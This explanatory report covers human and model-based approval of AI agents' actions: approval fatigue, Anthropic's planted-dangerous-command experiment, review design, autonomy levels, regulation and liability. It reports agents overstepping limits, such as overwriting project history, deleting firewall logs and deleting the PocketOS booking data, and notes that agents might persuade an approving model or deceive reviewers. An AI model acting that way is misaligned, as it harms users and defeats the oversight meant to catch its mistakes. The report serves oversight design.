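Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to requests as the requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, and says that people stop paying close attention over time. Ji and colleagues, among others, cite the 93% figure when discussing approval fatigue, but Anthropic's post doesn't report how long users looked at each prompt or how many of the approved actions were harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude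 Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most proposals may deserve approval. In the shop's case, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of proposals. The reviewers who catch 70% of the harmful ones would approve 98.6%, assuming they never reject a good one. Someone who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%, only two percentage points more than the perfect reviewer.

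An informative way to test human oversight is to slip in proposals known to be harmful and count how many people reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, though the people who worked through more prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

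The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably look more carefully, so the 13.6% shouldn't replace the 70% in the shop example. But the shop shouldn't assume 70% either. It could measure its own rate by planting a few harmful proposals that the gateway would never execute.

People seem to engage more with a whole plan than with its separate commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are presumably about preference rather than danger.

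Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more. Their interruption rate is about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic research. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt in time.

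### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a language model decide whether each risky action may go ahead. In the experiment, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

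Anthropic sells this product, and the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are harder to recognise. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the model allowed 17% of the actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed edit hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

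Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment suggests that people will review such changes well only if they have little else to review.

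The shop could arrange this by using fixed rules to select the 40 riskiest proposals each day. Suppose these include three of the four harmful ones, and that reviewers who spend ten minutes on each catch 90% instead of 70%. The work takes 6 hours 40 minutes, a third less than before. About 1.3 harmful changes a day still get through, slightly more than the original 1.2, but only 0.3 come from the riskiest group, compared with 0.9 when reviewers hurried through all 200. This works only if the rules reliably identify risky proposals.

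### What a reviewer needs to see

Take the agent's rule for silencing a test alert that would silence the live shop's checkout alerts too. A reviewer could see only the API request:

```
POST /alert-rules
{ match: "checkout", action: "silence" }
```

Or the gateway could work out what the request would do:

```
change:      silence every alert containing "checkout"
asked for:   silence one alert from checkout-test
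affects:     checkout-test, checkout (LIVE)
ends:        never
way back:    delete the rule; alerts missed meanwhile stay missed
```

The second version makes the mistake obvious. It names the exact target and the scope, which agents often get wrong, as Ji and colleagues found, and it shows whether anyone can undo the change. It also lets the reviewer compare the change with the original request.

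The gateway should get these facts from the control plane and a dry run, not from the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that approves its actions, because the agent might persuade that model to make a bad decision. An engineer can be misled the same way. In Pasquini and colleagues' attacks, deceived agents supported false explanations with correct details. An engineer needs the agent's diagnosis to judge whether the repair makes sense, but should see the measured facts first.

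Reviewers also need to see every part of a request. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical insider who asks a patching agent to install a security update on every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A reviewer who saw only "install security update" would approve a request that also destroys evidence. ASD's ACSC recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It also says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which changes need approval, since an agent that misjudges a change may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

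Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the same fatigue in code review. They think reviewing every line will turn into rubber-stamping once AI tools produce four to ten times as much code, and that engineers should review designs, intentions and policies instead. At the shop, engineers might approve a rule that lets an agent restart up to three checkout servers an hour when they run out of memory. An hour spent reviewing that rule could replace many three-minute approvals. But a mistake in the rule would affect every restart it covers, so engineers would still need to review a sample of the results.

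### How an agent might earn autonomy

Google uses human approval partly as a temporary stage. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent may work at L2 briefly while people learn to trust the safeguards.

Before promoting an agent, Google tests it on past incidents, but engineers don't have time to verify the correct answers to thousands of them. Google therefore sorts its evaluation data into three grades:

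| Grade | Who or what supplies the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | A human expert verifies it | Scarce, because it takes people's time |
| Silver | Software supplies it, and Google calibrates its confidence against gold data | Some answers are still wrong |
| Bronze | Software supplies it using rules of thumb | Nobody has measured how far to trust it |

Wrong automatic answers in the data distort the agent's score. Suppose an agent's choice matches the automatic answer in 900 of 1,000 incidents, which looks like 90% accuracy. Engineers then check a sample and find that the agent was right in 95% of the matches and in 30% of the mismatches, where the automatic answer was wrong. The agent's true accuracy is therefore 88.5% (855 correct matches plus 30 correct mismatches, out of 1,000). Google samples from different kinds of incident so that engineers check the rare kinds as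 well as the common ones.

Google promotes agents to L3 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios. The shop's agent might be allowed to restart a checkout server on its own but still need approval to move traffic to another data centre.

An agent's record under supervision can make it look safer than it is. In the example with 200 proposals a day, only 1.2 harmful changes a day reach the live system, a rate of 0.6%. If the shop promoted the agents because of that record and stopped reviewing their proposals, all four harmful proposals would go through each day, more than three times as many. The shop should count every harmful proposal as a failure, including those that a reviewer stopped.

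Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose an agent takes 300 independent actions and none does harm. If the true chance of harm per action is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

| Actions without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful changes a day at that rate, with 200 changes |
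|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The shop's agents would complete 300 actions in a day and a half. Even if none of those actions did harm, the agents could still average two harmful changes a day. Collecting 300 cases of an incident that happens once a week would take almost six years. Google has enough incidents to gather this evidence for common faults, but most companies don't.

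The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent and that future cases resemble past ones. If an agent restarts 300 servers during one outage based on one diagnosis, the restarts are closer to one case than to 300. A record from quiet weeks may not predict how the agent will behave during a sale. A new model can make different mistakes, so an operator that switches models should repeat its tests before relying on the old record.

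ASD's ACSC recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to withdraw autonomy as well as when to extend it. The shop could keep sending a random 5% of an L3 agent's proposals to an engineer. If the share of harmful proposals rises in any scenario, the shop could return the agent to L2 for that scenario.

### Will engineers still know how to step in?

When an agent reaches its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer who may not have handled one for weeks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to preserve manual skills that don't scale is "counterproductive". They want engineers to become "architects of AI safety" who set limits, choose evaluation data and govern the agents.

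Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators rather than eliminate them. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her reasons. Designers' errors can be a major source of problems, even though designers may regard the operator as unreliable. Designers also leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", often with little support, and physical skills deteriorate without use.

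Google's division of work closely fits this description, because agents are to handle routine incidents and leave new and complicated ones to people. Suppose ten engineers split the shop's 100 incidents a month equally. If agents take the 80 routine ones, each engineer goes from handling ten incidents a month to handling two, both hard, with much less recent practice using the same logs and tools.

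Google is right that some skills aren't worth keeping, such as switching databases by hand when a program does it far faster. But AWS's engineers needed manual skills to restore DynamoDB's addresses after automation deleted them. Designing safeguards also requires knowing how repairs go wrong, and today's engineers learned much of this by making repairs. Google's plan may therefore work better for them than for successors who have never handled a routine outage.

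So far the loss of skill is mostly a prediction. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a post that applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, says the loss isn't visible yet because people have been using agents for only a few months and still do much of the work themselves. It predicts that experts who only supervise will end up as beginners again.

The shop could reduce the risk by giving engineers a random 8 of the 80 routine incidents each month to handle without the agent. If an engineer needs 20 minutes for each and the agent would need 5, this adds two hours of repair time a month. The engineers would stay in practice, and the shop could fairly compare their work with the agent's.

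### What official guidance recommends

The 2026 joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies is stricter than much current practice. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also says a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Until standards and testing methods mature, the guidance says, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

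Google might meet this standard by letting an agent act alone only in minor incidents, but a customer who let Azure SRE Agent repair any production fault without approval probably wouldn't. Under the guidance, organisations should classify actions by likely impact and reversibility, so restarting one of many checkout servers could count as low-risk, while changing the orders database would not.

Stricter advice applies to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It advises operators to limit AI's active control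 of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. It also says it is better for data to flow out of the control network to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent way in. Building management systems count as operational technology, so a company that lets an agent adjust the cooling in its data centre should consider this advice, even if it doesn't cover the same agent's work on web servers.

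CISA worries more than Google does about staff losing their skills. It recommends that staff keep the ability to run equipment manually, learn to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, and have a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

Both documents are advice. CISA says its principles are voluntary and don't override existing law. ASD's ACSC describes its guidance as general material that readers shouldn't treat as legal advice.

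### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. A firm's management has ultimate responsibility for its technology risk, and the firm remains responsible when it uses an outside supplier.

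These duties apply whether an engineer or an agent makes the change. DORA's detailed rules also require firms to keep the function that approves changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. An L2 agent can easily meet this requirement because an engineer approves its plans. A bank with an L3 agent would have to show where the independent approval comes from. It might point to a separate gateway and to rules that its staff approved beforehand, but it would be wise to ask its supervisor before relying on this.

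The EU's NIS2 directive covers many sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Under the national laws that implement it, a covered company's management must approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and can be liable for failing to do so. Managers therefore can't treat an agent's permissions as a purely technical matter.

### Who answers for the damage

At least four parties can contribute to an accident. In the PocketOS case, each of them controlled something that might have prevented the deletion:

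| Party | In the PocketOS case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | PocketOS | Which files and tokens the agent could read |
| Model developer | Anthropic | How the model was trained to handle obstacles and destructive actions |
| Harness maker | Cursor | When the harness stopped the agent to ask |
| Platform | Railway | What the token allowed, and whether a deletion took effect at once |

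Legal liability depends on the contracts and local law, so a party that could have prevented the damage isn't necessarily liable for it. The car rental companies were customers of PocketOS, so they would normally seek compensation from PocketOS first. PocketOS could then try to recover its losses from its suppliers, but software contracts often limit what a customer can claim.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for individuals to claim against software makers, but it does little for companies. It treats software as a product and lets a person harmed by a defect claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive covers the destruction of personal files, but not of data used for professional purposes, so a European company that lost its booking records, as PocketOS did, couldn't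 use it to claim for them.

Companies have good reason to settle responsibility before an accident. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. CISA advises operators of industrial systems to negotiate contracts that make suppliers explain their products' AI features. It also wants operators to be able to turn those features off, and suppliers to warn them if the AI gives bad advice or acts inappropriately. A company that buys an agent for its servers could ask for the same terms, and for notice before the supplier changes the model.

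Assigning responsibility for damage requires good records. ASD's ACSC describes a case in which several agents jointly approve payments or update records and something goes wrong. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which part or design choice caused the error. For every change, the organization should keep the original request, the agent's identity and model version, what the reviewer saw, who approved it and the API's response. It should store these records where the agent can't alter them.

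The record of what the reviewer saw also protects the engineer who clicked "approve". If that engineer had to review 200 proposals a day, with three minutes for each and only the raw API request to go on, whoever designed the review bears much of the responsibility for a missed mistake.
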